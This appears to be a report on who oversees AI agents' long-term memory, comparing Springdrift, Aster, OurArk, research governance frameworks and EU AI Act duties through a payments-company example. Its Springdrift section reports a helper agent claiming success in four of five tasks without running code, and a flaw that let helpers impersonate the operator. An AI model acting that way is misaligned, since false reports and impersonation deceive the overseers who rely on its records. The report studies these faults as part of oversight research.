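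The argument against is that if nobody has to choose a custodian, often nobody will. In the payments company, the engineers who can open the store don't know which exceptions the finance manager allowed, and the finance staff who do know may have no access. Each group could reasonably assume that the other was checking. The 30-day period runs regardless, so a company that appoints a custodian only after an incident may find that the evidence is gone. Anthropic has also already made other choices for its customers, such as giving agents write access by default.

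The argument that the deployer should be the custodian is much stronger than the argument that there should be a custodian at all. Anthropic could require a named contact for any store that a whole team or company shares, and leave personal stores to the users they describe. The contact might not read anything, but there would be someone to receive the automatic notices and answer an investigator's questions.

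The payments company doesn't have to wait for such a rule. It could appoint the supervisor of accounts payable as custodian, since she knows the approval rules and did not make the exception, and give her direct access to the store. Managed Agents lists a store's changes with the newest first, so she could review each week's new entries without rereading the rest. The exported history should go to someone else, such as the internal auditor, because the supervisor will sometimes have made the change herself.

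## One person in charge of one assistant in Springdrift and Aster

In a company, a supervisor and an auditor can divide the work of looking after an assistant's memory, but someone who runs an assistant alone has nobody to share it with. Springdrift and Aster are experimental systems for this situation, each with one person in charge of one assistant. Springdrift's agent saves memories without asking, and its operator can trace them afterwards. Models that use Aster, by contrast, can only propose a lasting change, which a person then approves or rejects.

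### Springdrift and the "Artificial Retainer"

*Springdrift* (Brady, 2026) describes software that keeps an agent working for weeks at a time. Brady calls such a system an *Artificial Retainer*, by analogy with a solicitor or accountant whom a client keeps on retainer. It works for one particular person, remembers their affairs so that they don't have to explain everything again, and raises problems unprompted. It can refuse an instruction within its field if it gives a reason, just as a client would expect an accountant to refuse to file a false document. The person can insist, and the system then logs the override.

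The operator writes the agent's standing commitments in a file that the agent cannot change while it is running, and sets the limits for a series of safety checks. Before the agent uses a tool, a language model rates how important each of several concerns is and how badly the action would violate it. The system multiplies the two ratings for each concern, adds up the results and divides by the highest possible total. In one of Brady's examples, an email containing internal web addresses and technical terms scored 64 out of 125, or 0.51. The limit for emails was 0.50, so the system blocked it. If an action scores above a lower limit, the system also uses fixed rules to weigh the request against the operator's commitments. For example, a legal duty outranks a matter of daily operations.

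The payments company could write its two-approver rule into the commitments file. The system would then check the month-five payment against that rule, even though the supplier note contradicted it. But a language model would first have to recognise that the payment broke the rule, and the note might be in its input too. Brady ran the fixed rules on all 7,056 possible pairs of commitments and requests and found no inconsistencies. The rules therefore work as written, but the ratings they receive from the model can still be wrong.

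Memories do not need the operator's approval. After each round of work, a background process writes a reflection on what went well or badly. It turns this into a diary-like entry and a reusable "case" made up of a problem, a solution and an outcome.

Springdrift handles old memories partly with formulas. By default, its confidence in a stored fact halves every 30 days, so if the supplier note were a fact, confidence in it would fall to an eighth after 90 days. Each case also has a score, calculated as (successes + 1) / (times retrieved + 2), so a new case starts at 0.5. If the supplier note were a case and the assistant recorded three payments based on it as successes, its score would rise to 0.8. The score makes up only a tenth of a case's ranking in a search, but here it would favour the error, because a payment that skips the second approval still looks like a success.

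### The record of each decision

Brady argues that people cannot trust a long-lived agent, however capable, unless they can reconstruct its decisions. Springdrift therefore keeps its memories in ten stores that the software adds to but does not overwrite. It determines the agent's current beliefs by replaying the entries in order. A separate log records every language model call, tool use and safety-check decision, and links each one to the event that triggered it. By default, the system also saves a snapshot of everything every five minutes in Git, a program that tracks versions of files.

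To illustrate this, Brady reconstructs 56 seconds of work on 28 March 2026, using a separate program that reads the files without access to the running agent. The log records which model handled the request, the six calls to it and the five tool uses, two of which wrote to memory. In the payments case, an investigator could trace the month-five payment to the supplier note and then to the month-two conversation, with no 30-day limit on old versions.

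Keeping everything means that a correction leaves the original text on disk, which is awkward if the agent has saved an employee's medical details. The stores are also ordinary files, so the operator could probably edit them by hand. Springdrift can send its snapshots to a remote location, which someone other than the operator should control, as with the exports from Managed Agents.

### What the agent found in 23 days

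Brady reports on one agent, Curragh, and one operator over 23 days, 19 of them operating days. On 15 March, Curragh found that detailed records of the previous day's work were missing, although 20 diary entries had survived. It suggested that the records had existed only in temporary memory and disappeared in a restart. Its report led to repairs. Three days later, it examined why a helper agent that wrote code kept failing. In four of five tasks, the helper had reported success without running any code.

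The discovery on 21 March matters most for a custodian. Helper agents had a tool for asking the operator questions, but it put their text into the main agent's input channel as if the operator had typed it. A helper could impersonate the operator, and Curragh reported that its own monitoring data had not revealed this. The whole design depends on one person's authority, so a record that attributes a program's words to that person is a serious fault. Brady confirms the fault and says the tool has since been replaced.

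On 28 March, Curragh traced a second record-keeping fault to a missing final step in the software. The developers had fixed the same kind of fault elsewhere but overlooked this one. Brady writes that the agent made its diagnoses without explicit instruction, though this one began when someone asked Curragh how it was doing.

Brady searched Curragh's 494 diary entries for diagnostic keywords and chose these five episodes from the 98 matching entries as illustrations. The faults in the software were real, which is good evidence that Curragh got those cases right. But Brady did not check whether the diagnoses were accurate, so nobody knows how often Curragh reported a fault that did not exist. The search would also miss any fault that Curragh never wrote about.

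In Springdrift, a badly set safety check blocked everything the agent tried to send for several hours, including one-word replies. The operator found and fixed the fault, which an operator who couldn't read the code would have struggled to do. With only one agent and no comparison, Brady cannot show which parts of the design helped, or whether they would help a different operator. The deployment was also too short to reveal an error like the supplier note, which took three months to do any damage.

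### How Aster handles a proposed memory

Aster is a set of documents and procedures that lets a person continue a relationship with an AI companion across different companies' models. Its developer has managed organisations for 25 years and is not a researcher by training. At the start of a new chat, the person gives the model a short document called CURRENT, which contains the shared frame of reference and some firm limits. CURRENT is partly meant to let the model resume the relationship without claiming to remember conversations it has no record of.

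When a model identifies something worth keeping, such as an inconsistency or a limitation, it writes a proposal instead of adding it directly to the shared memory. The proposal separates the evidence from what the model inferred and what it could not verify. It carries a rating from a filtering procedure, which can let information through, hold it, rework it, return it for lack of evidence, block it or refer it to the person. A change becomes durable only when the person approves it. A chat product with its own memory feature could still save things separately, so this process may not cover everything a model might remember.

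Aster currently requires approval for everything, but its developer began to reconsider after a friend pointed out that people don't ask permission before remembering how someone takes their coffee. The newer idea has three levels. Changes to core identity and values, including who has final authority, would still need approval first. Preferences, recurring themes and tone could enter memory immediately, as long as the person could see and correct them later. The third level is less clear but seems to consist of principles that apply throughout, such as honesty about what the system has stored and what it has only inferred. The developer has not built this version and treats it as an open question.

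The developer reports that models passed 21 tests of whether they take up the framework properly. The results are firmest for Claude and for Kimi, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. The developer did not count an apparent pass by Google's Gemini after noticing that the prompt contained a name left over from another platform, and plans to repeat that test.

Nobody has independently verified any of the tests. They also provide little evidence about whether the person approves the right changes. The nearest thing to such evidence is an occasion when Aster flagged an inconsistency between two of its governing documents to the developer, who resolved it.

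### Approving a memory first or correcting it later

Under Aster's current procedure, the supplier note would have reached a person in month two. Ideally, the proposal would list the manager's message about one invoice as evidence and the rule about all invoices as an inference, making the mistake easy to spot. But if the model misinterpreted the message, it may present the rule as the manager's own words. Whether the mistake is caught also depends on who reads the proposal. The manager may approve it without much thought if she is trying to get an urgent invoice paid.

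With later correction, the note takes effect immediately and someone has until month five to find it. That is plenty of time for someone who is looking, but nothing prompts anyone to look. *On the Regulatory Potential of User Interfaces for AI Agent Governance* (2025) recommends that regulators stop developers from burying memory controls in a settings menu. Accessible controls help a user who already suspects an error, but the payments company had no reason to suspect one until the money was gone.

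Correcting the coffee memory later works well because the user notices the mistake at once and it does almost no harm. So it makes sense to treat the two kinds of memory differently, but someone or something has to sort them. The supplier note has nothing to do with the assistant's identity or values, so under the developer's newer idea it might be treated as a routine preference. A company would do better to sort memories by what they could lead to, so that only entries that loosen an approval rule, widen access or commit money would wait for a person's review.

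Approving every memory may also be impractical. Springdrift accumulated 483 cases and 494 diary entries, or about 51 memories per operating day. At two minutes each, the operator would have spent more than an hour and a half a day approving them. *What should AI forget?* (2026) argues that continuous review of individual memories is hard to sustain, and that users should be able to set the policy for what an assistant remembers. The payments company could decide once that no memory may change an approval requirement, but the software would still have to recognise any note that would change one.

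*Governed Collaborative Memory as Artificial Selection in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (Cuadros, Maiga and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that reduces the operator's work by requiring approval only for memories that several agents will share. Each agent's private notes, the archive and the records of current tasks have lighter rules. An agent that proposes a shared memory must supply evidence, and the operator decides whether to accept it. Rejected proposals stay on record, and a correction supersedes the old entry without erasing it. By 26 April 2026, the system held eight approved principles and 12 records of events, ten of which the operator had approved.

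One person can easily manage that number, but it is too small to show how the procedure would work in a busy office. Before the procedure existed, three false entries survived in an automatic memory until an audit found them. After it was introduced, an agent still made up an analysis of a source it had not read. The operator then approved a principle that agents should abstain rather than invent something. Cuadros and colleagues therefore present approval as a way to learn from errors and do not claim that it prevents them. They also acknowledge that the operator can become a bottleneck, be biased or lack the knowledge to judge a proposal. Their procedure might never have applied in the payments case, because a note used by only one assistant could stay in that assistant's private memory.

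### A design that names a human custodian

*Code Is the Body* (Zhao and Zhao, 2026) uses the word "custodian" in OurArk, its design for personal agents. The human custodian possesses both the agent's "body", which includes its code, prompts, tools and policies, and its private state, which includes its memories and passwords. The agent can propose changes to its body by preparing them in a separate copy, running tests and publishing the differences. A person then decides whether to adopt the changes. If an adopted update fails its health checks, the software restores the previous version.

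Individual memories do not go through this procedure. If the payments assistant ran on OurArk, the custodian would have to approve any change to the two-approver policy in the agent's body, but the assistant could, without approval, save a note that undermined the policy. The custodian would have the note and could presumably delete it, but would have to find it first.

The evidence comes from one development team. All 753 automated tests of the main agent passed, but most used simulated services, and none measured how much work the reviews take. Zhao and Zhao note that someone could alter the records of tasks and changes without leaving a trace.

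### When one person does everything

Aster's developer also uses it, acts as its custodian and evaluates its tests. Brady doesn't identify Springdrift's operator, but the operator also repaired the software, so it may well have been Brady. Having one person in all these roles has advantages for a personal assistant, because the user knows best whether a memory about their preferences is correct, and a user who designed the system can fix mistakes quickly.

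When one person is in charge, a single misunderstanding can affect every stage. Someone who holds a mistaken belief may write it into the rules, approve memories that agree with it and design tests that fail to catch it. Aster's developer, for example, saw the models' habit of saying they have no feelings or body as an obstacle and spent a long time overcoming it. Aster had no second reviewer, who might have considered the habit a useful safeguard. The developer asks whether human approval reduces risk or merely moves the unaudited judgement from the model to the reviewer, but nobody is in a position to find out when there is only one reviewer.

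Springdrift's logged overrides have the same limitation, because the operator who insists on an action is also the person who reads the log. Having a colleague check the overrides and a few saved memories each month would help, even without deliberate abuse.

Replacing the person in charge is harder than moving the agent to a new machine or runtime. Brady lists the transfer of an Artificial Retainer to a new principal as an open question, including what it would preserve and lose. Zhao and Zhao (2026), in *Runtime-Independent Persistent Agents*, moved an established agent from a laptop to a desktop and back, and then from OpenAI's Codex to Anthropic's Claude Code. Its recorded identity and memory survived both changes.

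In Zhao and Zhao's procedure, the old copy stops accepting work before the transfer, and a custodian authorises the new copy to take over. This is meant to prevent two copies from acting as the same agent, though it cannot stop a stray copy that has working passwords. Zhao and Zhao assume that the custodians are trustworthy. Their procedure covers a change of model, computer or chat service, but not a change of custodian.

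A new custodian would inherit the files but not necessarily the reasons for past decisions. Springdrift's log would help, although it already had 24,035 entries after 19 operating days. Aster's proposals would be quicker to read, if the previous custodian had kept them and noted the reason for each approval or rejection.

If the payments assistant's custodian left in month four and nobody replaced them, the effect would depend on when the custodian was supposed to review memories. If new memories needed approval before being saved, proposals would pile up and the assistant would stop learning, which someone would probably notice. If the custodian only corrected memories afterward, the assistant would keep saving and using new ones, and nothing would look different. In either case, the supplier note would remain if the custodian had approved or overlooked it. The company could prepare by naming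 a deputy with access to the memory store and the power to suspend the assistant.

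## Research frameworks for approving, tracing and undoing memory changes

Springdrift and Aster each reflect one developer's view of how a person should oversee memory. Several research groups have tried to define general, testable requirements for how a memory system handles adding, using and removing memories. Most of this work concerns software, and the researchers rarely specify who should operate the controls. It still matters to custodians, because they can approve, trace or undo a change only if the system keeps the right records.

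### The five requirements of Verifiable Memory Governance

Lin, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *A Survey on Long-Term Memory Security in LLM Agents*, set out a framework called Verifiable Memory Governance. A system has to meet five requirements at the same time:

- **Write authorisation.** Every entry has an identified source, and the system checks that this source may write it before the entry joins long-term memory.
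- **Provenance visibility.** An authorised auditor can trace any entry back through every merge and summary to the event that produced it.
- **Principal-scoped retrieval.** A search returns only the entries that whoever is asking may see at that moment. A "principal" is a person or program with its own permissions.
- **Rollbackability.** The system keeps recovery points from which it can restore an earlier state without reviving anything that someone has since deleted or restricted.
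- **Verified forgetting.** After a deletion, the chance of recovering the deleted content stays below a limit fixed in advance.

To make this possible, each entry carries its source, scope, provenance record and version. For the supplier note, the source would be whoever the system holds responsible for writing it, and the provenance record would lead to the manager's message in month two. The version would distinguish the original wording from later rewrites, much as Anthropic's version history does. Scope here means only the people and programs that may currently see the entry, whereas in Ding and colleagues' survey it also covers tasks and dates. None of the four fields would therefore record that the manager's exception covered a single invoice.

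The note might also pass the write check, because the finance manager is a legitimate user and the company allows the assistant to save notes. The check establishes only whether a source may write, so an inaccurate entry can pass. Lin and colleagues acknowledge that an authorised summariser can turn a tentative remark into an apparent fact. Before the assistant acts on a memory, they want a separate check of whether the memory has a factual basis and whether the assistant has permission to act. In the payments case, that later check could have stopped the payment.

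### Rollback and forgetting as formal conditions

Lin and colleagues also write each requirement as a formal condition. Slightly simplified, the one for rollback is:

L(rollback(M, t₀)) = P(L(M₀))

M is the memory now, and M₀ is the memory as it stood at the earlier time t₀. L selects the live part, which the assistant can use, and P applies today's deletions and access rules. If the payments company returns the assistant to month one, the usable memory must match that of month one, minus anything since deleted or restricted. An ordinary backup would fail this condition. If an employee had details of her sick leave deleted in month three, restoring a backup from month one would bring them back. The condition also leaves the audit history intact, so nobody could use a rollback to hide what happened in between.

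The condition for forgetting is a limit on a probability:

Pr[the question q recovers X after the deletion of X] ≤ ε

The tester draws q from an agreed set of questions that try to extract the deleted content X. With ε at 0.01, the deletion passes only if these questions succeed at most 1% of the time on average. The tester must choose ε before the test and show that X was recoverable before the deletion, since otherwise a pass would prove nothing. The result holds only for the storage locations and kinds of question that the test covered.

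An assistant that remembered nothing could easily meet most of these conditions, so Lin and colleagues add a test of usefulness. The assistant must reach a minimum score on work that depends on memory, and that minimum must be higher than its score with memory switched off.

Thorough deletion can remove much of what an assistant remembers. LinEra, a design by Ameur, Mokhtari and Bouzefrane that Lin and colleagues summarise, records every source the model could see when it wrote a memory. Deleting a source makes everything derived from it unreadable. In a test on ten long conversations, forgetting 1 per cent of the turns erased 73 per cent of the derived memories when the model had summarised whole sessions, but 3.8 per cent when it had worked from four turns at a time. The score for answering questions from what remained fell from 27.8 to 13.8 with whole-session summaries, and from 31.8 to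 30.7 with the four-turn passages. A company that expects to remove single remarks should have its assistant write memories from short stretches of conversation.

Less thorough deletion can fail to repair the damage. In experiments by Shang and colleagues, also in the survey, agents built new skills out of earlier ones. Removing the harmful original skills recovered little of the lost performance. Removing all their descendants too recovered more, but not all, of it, and relied on perfect knowledge of which skills descended from which.

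Verifiable Memory Governance is a specification, and nobody has yet shown that a working system meets it. Lin and colleagues compare it with papers on two memory systems. They find that the Mem0 paper does not specify write authorisation or rollback, while the MemOS paper describes most of the necessary records. They did not test either system against the specification, and they disclose that some of them also worked on MemOS.

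They also propose a test in which a colleague loses access to a confidential document and later regains it, but they don't report running the test. An assistant could fail by using the document in the colleague's handover notes after access ended, or by refusing to share it after access was restored because the assistant remembered the earlier refusal. Designers who treat withholding as safe could easily overlook the second error.

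### Checks before writing and before reading

*Governing Evolving Memory in LLM Agents* proposes a design called Stability and Safety Governed Memory, which puts a separate layer of software between the agent and its memory store. An ordinary agent, by contrast, both writes its memory and judges whether what it writes is correct.

When the agent proposes a memory, the layer compares it with a protected set of core facts and rejects it if it contradicts any of them. The payments company could make its two-approver rule a core fact. The layer should then reject the month-two note, "Invoices from this supplier need no second approval", because it contradicts that rule. This works only if the software recognises the contradiction. The layer might also reject an accurate note that the manager had waived the rule once. The paper gives an example of this problem, in which a strict filter may reject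 the new address of a user who has moved house because it conflicts with the old one.

When the agent searches its memory, the layer takes the entries most similar to the query and removes those that the user may not see, that lack a trusted source, or that have gone stale. A formula determines staleness:

freshness = exp(−(time since last retrieval / η)^κ)

η controls how quickly memories fade, and κ controls whether they fade mostly early or mostly late. With η at 30 days and κ at 1, a memory scores 0.37 after 30 days without use and 0.05 after 90. The clock restarts whenever the agent retrieves a memory, so this decay would do little about the supplier note. If the supplier sent an invoice every month, the note would stay fresh however wrong it was. In Springdrift, confidence in a fact falls with age, which suits such errors better.

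The system keeps a working memory that the agent can change and an append-only log of the original interactions. In the last step, reconciliation, software periodically replays the log and corrects the working memory. The paper gives a short proof that this limits the gradual distortion caused by repeated summarising. If each rewrite adds an error of at most ε, a hundred rewrites can add up to 100ε. With reconciliation after every ten rewrites, the total stays below about 10ε, plus any error that reconciliation leaves.

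The proof assumes that reconciliation succeeds, which is the hard part. The log would contain the manager's words about one invoice, but software would still have to work out that the note overstated them. *Governing Evolving Memory in LLM Agents* reports no experiments and leaves others to test its predictions that the checks will limit distortion, that access rules will reduce leaks without making the agent worse at its work, and that checking each write will slow the system down. Running the checks in the background could save time, but a bad memory could then influence the agent before it was checked.

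A log that can only grow makes deletion difficult, as do Springdrift's stores. Verifiable Memory Governance offers a partial solution, because a memory's text can be deleted without losing the record of which memories came from which.

These checks compare a memory with rules and with its source, but a memory can match both even when the reason for it no longer holds. Contextual Memory Intelligence, which Kristy Wedel proposed in 2025, would preserve the rationale for a decision along with the decision. In its medical example, software keeps the reasoning and looks for signs that the context has changed, while a clinician judges whether the rationale is outdated and revises it. This too is an untested conceptual design, but the idea suits the payments case well. The exception was made because an approver was ill. If the assistant had saved that reason with the note, anyone who read it after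 the approver returned could have seen that the exception no longer applied.

### What the survey of 435 works found about recovery

The lack of testing is common in this field. Ding and colleagues labelled each of their 435 works by type, by subject area, by the stages of a memory's life that it dealt with, and by the six properties. A work could carry several labels. The counts for five of the ten stages show the imbalance:

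| Stage | Works | Share of 435 |
|---|---|---|
| Retrieving memories | 269 | 62% |
| Writing memories | 200 | 46% |
| Auditing their use | 88 | 20% |
| Forgetting | 66 | 15% |
| Rolling back | 27 | 6% |

Authority was the rarest of the six properties, appearing in 72 works. Ding and colleagues found no work that reported how often recovery from corrupted memory succeeded or what resources it required.

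The imbalance doesn't seem to come from a careless search. Most of the 15 search rounds targeted neglected subjects such as rollback, permissions and deletion, but they raised the share of governance work only from about a sixth to a third. A second coder labelled 236 of the works without seeing the original labels, and agreement was 0.82 on the stages and 0.74 on the properties. The collection doesn't include every relevant work, so the 6 per cent figure shouldn't be read as an estimate for research as a whole. Interest is also growing, as the share of works that touched on forgetting, auditing or rollback rose from 12 per cent for 2023 to 46 per cent for 2026, although many of the latest works are preprints.

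Two works in the collection bear directly on what a custodian can achieve. Dash and colleagues examined 2,050 real memory entries and found that the system had created 96 per cent of them silently, without the user's authorisation. A custodian who waited for users to report bad entries would therefore be relying on people who mostly didn't know the entries existed. Zhou and colleagues found that agents usually violated a user's earlier correction even when they recalled it.

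The survey by Lin and colleagues reports more encouraging evidence from Mao and colleagues, who studied notes that stated a user's claim more confidently than the user had. When the researchers edited those notes, the agents relied on the claim less. So corrections can help, but a custodian should check how the assistant behaves afterward and not assume that correcting the file has solved the problem.

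### A pilot test of governed memory

Ding and colleagues designed the Always-On Evaluation Protocol to test whether an assistant has managed its memory correctly, whereas ordinary memory tests check whether it gives the right answer. They piloted a version called AOEP-v0. The tester sends the system a series of events, such as a new fact, a restart, a deletion request and a withdrawn permission. Each event carries details that a plain note would lack, including how far to trust its source, which earlier entry it replaces, and a counter that goes up whenever permissions change. At the end, the tester asks neutral questions and uses fixed rules to determine the system's state, ignoring any claims the system makes about its own good conduct.

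The pilot produced two scores. One covers 15 obligations, such as recording a deletion, reporting the current permissions, pointing out a conflict between two people's instructions, and logging a rollback. The other covers 41 prohibitions, such as a ban on revealing a deleted address. A combined score would have overrated a system with no memory, since it cannot leak anything.

Ding and colleagues ran seven systems through nine scenarios:

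| System | Obligations met (of 15) | Prohibitions respected (of 41) |
|---|---|---|
| Reference program that applies the protocol's rules directly | 15 | 41 |
| No memory | 0 | 41 |
| Full text of events, most recent retrieved | 7 | 40 |
| Full text of events, all supplied to the model | 7 | 40 |
| Full text of events, most similar retrieved | 7 | 40 |
| Short facts extracted from events, in the style of Mem0 | 4 | 38 |
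| The Mem0 package, run locally | 3 | 36 |

The three full-text systems scored the same although they searched in different ways. They did well when the model could infer the answer from the text, such as whether someone had deleted a value, but badly when the answer depended on a record that nobody had kept, such as which permissions were now in force. Extracting short facts lowered performance further because it discarded details that the full text had happened to preserve.

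The gap persisted when Ding and colleagues changed the set-up. Given the full text, the four language models they tried met four to seven obligations, and in five runs with some randomness in its replies, the model met six to eight. In three longer scenarios based on realistic office and shopping tasks, the reference program met all nine obligations, the full-text systems met four, and the Mem0-style system met two.

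The same researchers wrote the rules, the scenarios and the reference program. The program's perfect score shows that a system can meet all the obligations together, but it is weak evidence of whether a product could. The models were also small, with at most 8 billion parameters, so a current commercial model given every event might infer more. Ding and colleagues present the pilot as a demonstration, not a ranking of products. It involved no human reviewers, so it can show that a system brings a conflict to someone's attention, but not that the person then settles it well.

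### When the records about memories are wrong

All of these designs rely on records about each memory, such as whether it is current, replaced or deleted. *Governance-State Corruption in Long-Term Memory for LLM Agents* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested what happens when such a record is wrong but the memory itself is intact. The study ran 731 tasks from three existing benchmarks on models from six companies, including GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Sonnet 5. The models faced each task with correct records, with a faulty record, and with the fault repaired, while the stored text, the question and the model's settings stayed the same.

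In one case, a user asked for the week's to-do list. The memory store held two items, but a faulty record kept one from reaching the model. According to an automatic score, all six models answered correctly with the right records, incorrectly with the faulty one, and correctly again after the repair.

The fault changed the model's input in 96.25 per cent of 2,080 pairs of correct and faulty versions. The best evidence about the answers comes from 298 sets that Liu and colleagues evaluated more carefully. On LongMemEval, a test of memory for long conversations, the fault reduced the share of correct answers from 70.9 to 30.4 per cent, and the repair restored 39.2 percentage points. On Memora, which checks that an answer includes what it should and omits what the user wanted forgotten, the average score fell from 67.1 to 36.5 out of 100. The repair restored 26.2 points, leaving the score 4.4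 points below its original level.

The drop is large, but the size of the recovery should be interpreted with care because Liu and colleagues repaired the records with the correct status, which they already had from the benchmarks. The repair always restored what the model saw, which confirms that their software worked, but it doesn't show that anyone could discover the correct status in a real company. The 298 sets were also not a random sample. For the full set of tasks, the average drop of 27.6 points rests on an automatic scorer that agreed with more careful judgements on only 60 of 96 LongMemEval answers. Chance also played some part, since 9 of 30 LongMemEval results changed when the researchers reran the same input.

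A custodian who read only the text of the memories would have found nothing wrong in any of these cases. Custodians therefore need to see each entry's status and a log of which entries the software passed to the model. Liu and colleagues recommend keeping such a log and withholding any memory whose status the software cannot verify. But if the payments assistant's software could not verify the status of the two-approver rule, withholding the rule would remove the safeguard. The software should then also hold back the payment until someone has checked the rule's status.

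### Auditing text and auditing weights

The memories discussed so far have been text, or records attached to text. An auditor can read a text entry beside the message it came from, change one sentence, and confirm that the other entries did not change. Comparing two versions of the supplier note would show which words changed.

An assistant might instead learn the exemption through further training, which adjusts the model's weights. An auditor could compare the weights from before and after, but would see many small numerical changes rather than a readable statement about a supplier. It would be more practical to question the model and draw conclusions from its answers. If nothing in the answers suggests an exemption, the auditor still can't tell whether it is absent or the questions missed it.

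It can be hard to confirm that information has been removed from a model's weights. Ding and colleagues describe work by Spohn and colleagues in which rephrased prompts could recover a concept that a model had supposedly unlearned. Yu and colleagues found that when a model is trained in several stages, the order of those stages affects the result of an attempted removal, so an auditor would need the full training history. Zhang and colleagues showed that a dishonest provider could keep the data and still pass a test meant to verify its removal.

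Some memory systems store information as numbers that are neither text nor trained weights. In MemT-1.0, which Lin and colleagues discuss, each new experience changes a grid of numbers while the trained weights stay fixed. To correct a fact, an auditor would need evidence of which updates led the system to recall it. Other systems save the model's intermediate calculations so they don't have to repeat them. Zhu and colleagues found that a model could reach a different decision when it reused saved calculations than when it worked afresh from the same visible text. An auditor of such a system has to read the text and also know what went into the saved calculations and which model made them.

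A custodian can find a sentence stored as text, question it and delete it, although reading it does not show how the model will act on it. This is a good reason for a company to keep approval rules and exceptions in text, even if it lets an assistant learn writing style or other low-risk habits through changes to its weights.

### The decisions left to people

The frameworks and tests differ in how much they leave to human judgement:

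| Framework or test | Decisions for software | Decisions for a person |
|---|---|---|
| Verifiable Memory Governance | Enforcing the rules on writing, access, rollback and deletion | Settling doubtful writes, unless a written policy does so, and using the auditor's view of provenance |
| Stability and Safety Governed Memory | Rejecting writes, filtering searches and reconciling memory with the log | None specified, though someone has to choose the core facts and the access rules |
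| Contextual Memory Intelligence | Keeping the rationale and detecting that the context has changed | Judging whether the rationale still holds, and revising it |
| AOEP-v0 | Tracking permissions, deletions and conflicts, and blocking actions that lack current permission | Granting permissions and requesting deletions, which the pilot scripted in advance |
| Liu and colleagues' stress test | Using status records to select what the model sees | None, because the benchmarks supplied the correct status |

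The supplier note shows why software can't make all of these decisions. A program can detect that the note conflicts with the two-approver rule, but someone who knows the business has to determine whether the company wants to let the manager waive that rule and, if her message was ambiguous, whether she meant one invoice or every invoice.

People could do some of this work in advance. Lin and colleagues cite VerificAgent, by Nguyen and colleagues, in which people check proposed memories before the system freezes them. A custodian then doesn't have to approve every later note, but the frozen set can't adapt until someone reviews it again.

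Whoever chooses the core facts in Stability and Safety Governed Memory probably holds the greatest power in any of these designs, because those facts determine what the assistant may learn afterwards. If the finance manager could add "established suppliers are exempt" to the core facts, the software would enforce her exception and reject memories that contradicted it. The paper doesn't say who should hold this power or review its use. Verifiable Memory Governance comes closer to dividing this power, since an authorised auditor can trace every entry and a rollback cannot erase the audit history. The payments company could let the supervisor of accounts payable propose changes to the core facts, require the finance director's approval, and let the internal auditor see each entry's provenance.

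## Assigned human overseers and record-keeping in law and official guidance

Researchers mostly don't say who should operate these controls. The European Union's AI Act, which came into force in August 2024 and applies in stages, will require companies that use a "high-risk" AI system to keep its logs for at least six months and to assign specific people to oversee it. These duties have not yet begun, cover only some assistants, and contain no reference to stored memories.

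The Act divides most duties between providers and deployers. A provider develops an AI system and sells it or puts it into use under its own name, while a deployer uses the system in its work, and a company can be both. If the payments company built a high-risk assistant for its own use on a service such as Claude Managed Agents, it would be the deployer and probably also the provider.

### Which assistants are high-risk

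An AI system can be high-risk because it is part of a regulated product, such as a lift or a medical device, if a failure could endanger people and the product needs an outside safety assessment. It can also be high-risk if its provider intends it for a use listed in Annex III of the Act, which covers biometrics, critical infrastructure, education, employment, essential services such as credit and public benefits, law enforcement, migration, justice, and elections. A provider may exempt a listed system that poses no significant risk, but must document its reasons before selling it.

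| What the assistant is for | Likely status | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Paying suppliers' invoices | Not high-risk | Annex III lists no such use |
| Ranking job applicants | High-risk | Employment is on the list |
| Deciding whether to lend to a private customer | High-risk | Credit is an essential service |
| Managing one person's diary at home | Not high-risk | The use is not on the list, and someone using AI for personal purposes is not a deployer |
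| Office work of every kind, with no consistent limits on use | High-risk, according to draft guidance | The provider's description includes high-risk uses |

The last row follows the European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026). If a provider presents an assistant as suitable for almost anything, the Commission would treat it as high-risk, especially where high-risk uses are feasible and foreseeable. Forbidding those uses in the terms of service would not change this if the advertising promoted them. The payments company could therefore be deploying a high-risk system even though it uses the assistant only to pay invoices. The Commission's general principles leave open whether the company's duties would then be lighter.

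The draft guidelines are not binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively. The law firm Jones Day nevertheless expects regulators to use the guidelines as a benchmark (*Draft EU Guidelines Clarify When AI Systems Are High-Risk*, 2026). Another firm, Arthur Cox, notes that human involvement does not affect an assistant's classification under the draft, so a company could not avoid the high-risk rules by appointing a custodian.

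An assistant's legal status can also change when it is put to a new use. Suppose the payments assistant's notes record which employees approve invoices late, and a manager starts asking it to help grade their performance. Evaluating workers is an Annex III use, so the company may have changed the system's intended purpose and become its provider. Under *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, the original provider would then have to hand over technical documentation, disclose known faults and give access for testing, unless it had clearly ruled out high-risk uses. A custodian who regularly read the notes might notice the new use before anyone had used the assistant to grade an employee.

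### How the Digital Omnibus changed the dates

The Omnibus took effect on 27 July 2026 and mainly postponed the high-risk duties. The start date moved from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027 for Annex III systems, and from 2 August 2027 to 2 August 2028 for systems in regulated products. Legislators attributed the delay to late technical standards and the slow creation of national authorities. They did not change Articles 12, 14 and 26, which cover logs, human oversight and deployers' duties.

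For regulated products, the Commission may limit some requirements, including those on logs and oversight design, where product law already gives at least equal protection. It cannot use this power to limit a deployer's duty to assign overseers. Legislators moved machinery almost entirely out of the Act and asked the Commission to add AI requirements to the machinery rules instead.

The European Union also exempts systems already in service on the start date, unless their design changes significantly afterwards. Public authorities must comply by August 2030 regardless. A company might, for example, start using a recruitment assistant with memory in November 2027 and let it write notes for years. Each note could affect how it ranks applicants, but an ordinary note is probably not a change of design, so the new duties might never apply. This is an interpretation, and a regulator might decide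 differently about an assistant that rewrites its own core instructions.

Until the new dates, the nearest general duty concerns AI literacy, which means staff knowing enough about AI to use it sensibly. This will remain the nearest duty for assistants that are not high-risk. The Omnibus weakened it, so companies must now take measures to support their staff's AI literacy but need not guarantee that any individual reaches a particular level. People who oversee high-risk systems will have to meet a stricter standard.

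### What an overseer must be able to do

*Article 26*, the European Commission's online copy of that part of the Act, requires deployers to assign oversight to "natural persons" with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. A company could not meet this requirement by naming its finance department or another AI system. But Article 26 does not require it to publish the overseers' names or to appoint a successor when one leaves. The legal duty also stays with the deployer, so the Act does not make the overseer answerable to a regulator.

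Providers have to make the overseer's job possible. The European Commission's *Article 14*, which gives the current text, lists what overseers must be able to do, as far as is appropriate and proportionate:

- understand the system's abilities and limits, and monitor it for anomalies and unexpected performance
- remain aware that people tend to rely too much on a system's output, which is known as automation bias
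- interpret the output correctly
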